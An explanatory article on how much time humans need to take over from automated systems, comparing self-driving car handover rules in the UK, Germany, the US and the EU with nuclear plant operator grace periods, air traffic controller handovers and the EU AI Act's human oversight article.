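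*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the car must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, that normally means a complete stop with the parking brake on. The negotiators left remote assistance for later, and GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

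### Few cars to apply the rules to

Very few people own a Level 3 car. By the end of 2025, Mercedes-Benz had put its Drive Pilot system on the S-Class and the electric EQS. The system worked at up to 95 km/h on German motorways and up to 40 mph in California and Nevada. BMW had offered a system on the 7 Series in Germany that worked at up to 60 km/h. In January 2026, Mercedes said it would leave Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class for the time being, after weak demand for the expensive option. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, but only for designated fleets on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

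Britain keeps a list of cars that can legally drive themselves, and in 2025 it was still empty. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a car approved under Regulation 157 should qualify for the list if the approval covers the UK, but the agency checks each car for evidence that it can follow British traffic rules.

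So few of these cars are in use that very little is known about how ordinary owners respond to transition demands after months of uneventful driving. The 10-second rule is therefore based mainly on simulator studies and engineering judgement.

### Who is answerable while the driver catches up

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car the *user-in-charge*. This person can reach the controls but does not count as the driver while the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence. They are still responsible for things other than the driving, such as making sure the car is insured.

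The protection continues after a transition demand until the transition period ends or the person takes control. The Act requires a signal that anyone who may legally sit in the seat can perceive, and a period long enough for that person to prepare and take over, but it doesn't set a number of seconds. The car must drive safely and legally in the meantime and deal safely with a person who never responds. The joint report behind the Act, from the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, has a heading on "sufficient time to gain situational awareness".

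This is probably the closest any of these laws comes to allowing for the delay, but responsibility still transfers at a single moment. Someone who grabs the wheel after three seconds becomes the driver then, and loses the protection they would have kept by using the whole period to look around. This gives drivers a sensible incentive to look around first, if they know about it. The Department for Transport's study recommends telling people to put other activities aside completely and find out what is happening before they take over, because participants interpreted "as soon as you feel ready" differently.

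Most of the Act still depends on detailed regulations. The government has said it aims to issue permits for driverless taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026 and to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Vehicle Certification Agency's page, last updated in May 2026, still refers to the older listing system under a 2018 law.

### Rules for remote operators

In the United States, no federal rule says how quickly a remote assistant must respond, how many cars one assistant may serve or what the screen must show. States set their own rules. California requires companies to train remote operators and to maintain a communication link between them and their driverless cars. Since July 2026, it has also required a device that lets emergency crews talk to someone remotely, and companies must direct their cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official message.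 This deadline limits how long the public waits for a response, but it doesn't give the remote person time to understand the scene.

The UK Act will require a licensed organisation to oversee cars that have no user-in-charge. According to the Department for Transport's study, the organisation's tasks are to respond to alerts, insure and maintain the vehicles, and make sure they operate safely. On the separate issue of remote driving, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government in 2023 to ban it on public roads when the driver is out of sight of the vehicle, unless the operator has special permission. It also argued that a remote driver should not be liable for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

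German law has been more specific since 2021. A driverless vehicle needs a *technical supervisor*, a qualified person who can switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The vehicle has to signal that it needs approval "with sufficient time reserve". The supervisor should approve a manoeuvre only if they can judge the situation from the vehicle's data and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies, and bring itself to a safe state if the manoeuvre would endanger people.

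A rule like Germany's might have helped at the school bus in Austin. If the agent's picture was too poor to show the stop arms, the rule would have given the agent a reason to withhold an answer. It would have helped less if the agent misread a clear picture.

Germany regulates remote driving separately, through a five-year trial that began in December 2025 in approved areas. EU rules for fully automated vehicles also separate remote driving from remote assistance. According to DGITM (2024), a French transport directorate, these rules bar a "remote intervention operator" from driving the vehicle and require the automation to keep driving while the operator helps.

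### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

In many countries, designers of nuclear plants have to assume that operators do nothing useful for a set period at the start of an accident, often 30 minutes. Automatic systems must keep the reactor safe during that time. The United States has no single figure, so designers there justify a time for each action, which may be shorter than 30 minutes.

The reason is the same delay that affects drivers, on a longer scale. Hundreds of alarms may sound in the first minutes, and several different faults can produce similar readings. A 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann for the US nuclear regulator estimated how likely a control room crew is to have failed to diagnose a single abnormal event after a given time:

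| Time since the event | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed it |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Almost certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

These numbers come mostly from expert judgement, so they reflect what analysts assumed rather than what crews did. Still, they explain why half an hour seemed a reasonable cutoff.

The rule normally restricts the designer. Operators may act sooner, and the grace period protects a plant only if they don't undo what the automation is doing. At Three Mile Island in 1979, pumps started automatically and sent emergency water into the reactor about two minutes after the accident began. Less than three minutes later, the operators cut the flow because a gauge reading led them to think there was too much water, when the reactor was losing it through a stuck valve. More than two hours passed before someone closed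 off the leak, after a supervisor who had just arrived looked at the readings afresh.

Regulators also allow exceptions. A designer may rely on an earlier action if it is simple, the instruments clearly show that it is needed and crews have practised it. Some newer reactors instead need no operator action for 72 hours.

A driver can't have 30 minutes to take over a car, but also has less need for them, because a car that has stopped in a safe place can stay there as long as necessary. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so something has to keep cooling it while people think.

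### Relieving an air traffic controller

When one air traffic controller relieves another, the person taking over decides when they are ready. Under the US procedure, the incoming controller first watches the position and listens to the traffic. The outgoing controller then gives a briefing from a checklist that includes weather, closed airspace and aircraft with unusual needs. The incoming controller asks questions and says when they are taking over. The outgoing controller stays a little longer to check that nothing is missing and that the new controller is coping.

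A driver alerted by a chime gets neither the briefing nor the overlap that air traffic controllers have at a handover. The briefing supplies history that no display shows, such as which pilot has already misheard two instructions. The overlap keeps someone who understands the traffic in charge until the transfer.

Even so, reviews of US error reports have found that many mistakes occur in a controller's first half hour at a position. Whether this is more than expected depends on how long controllers work at a time. If errors were spread evenly over a 90-minute session, a third would fall in the first 30 minutes. If half did, the error rate would be twice as high in that period as afterwards. In a one-hour session, the same half would mean no increase. Handovers may also happen at particular times of day, when traffic is lighter or heavier than usual. The reports are a good reason to brief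 carefully, but they don't show how much risk a handover adds.

### What the EU's AI law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. As far as is appropriate, the system must enable the overseer to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it is behaving abnormally and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

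These duties cover knowledge of the machine well, but they cover knowledge of the individual case much less and set no minimum time to acquire it. A benefits officer who understands the software perfectly may still have only 40 seconds to review a family's file. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't mention how many minutes they should have for each decision. A court could decide that oversight at such a pace is not effective, though the text leaves that open.

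A stricter rule applies to identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This requirement adds a pause, but two people who each glance at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, because vehicle approval law covers them, but the EU must take it into account when writing new vehicle rules. The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as those used in hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.
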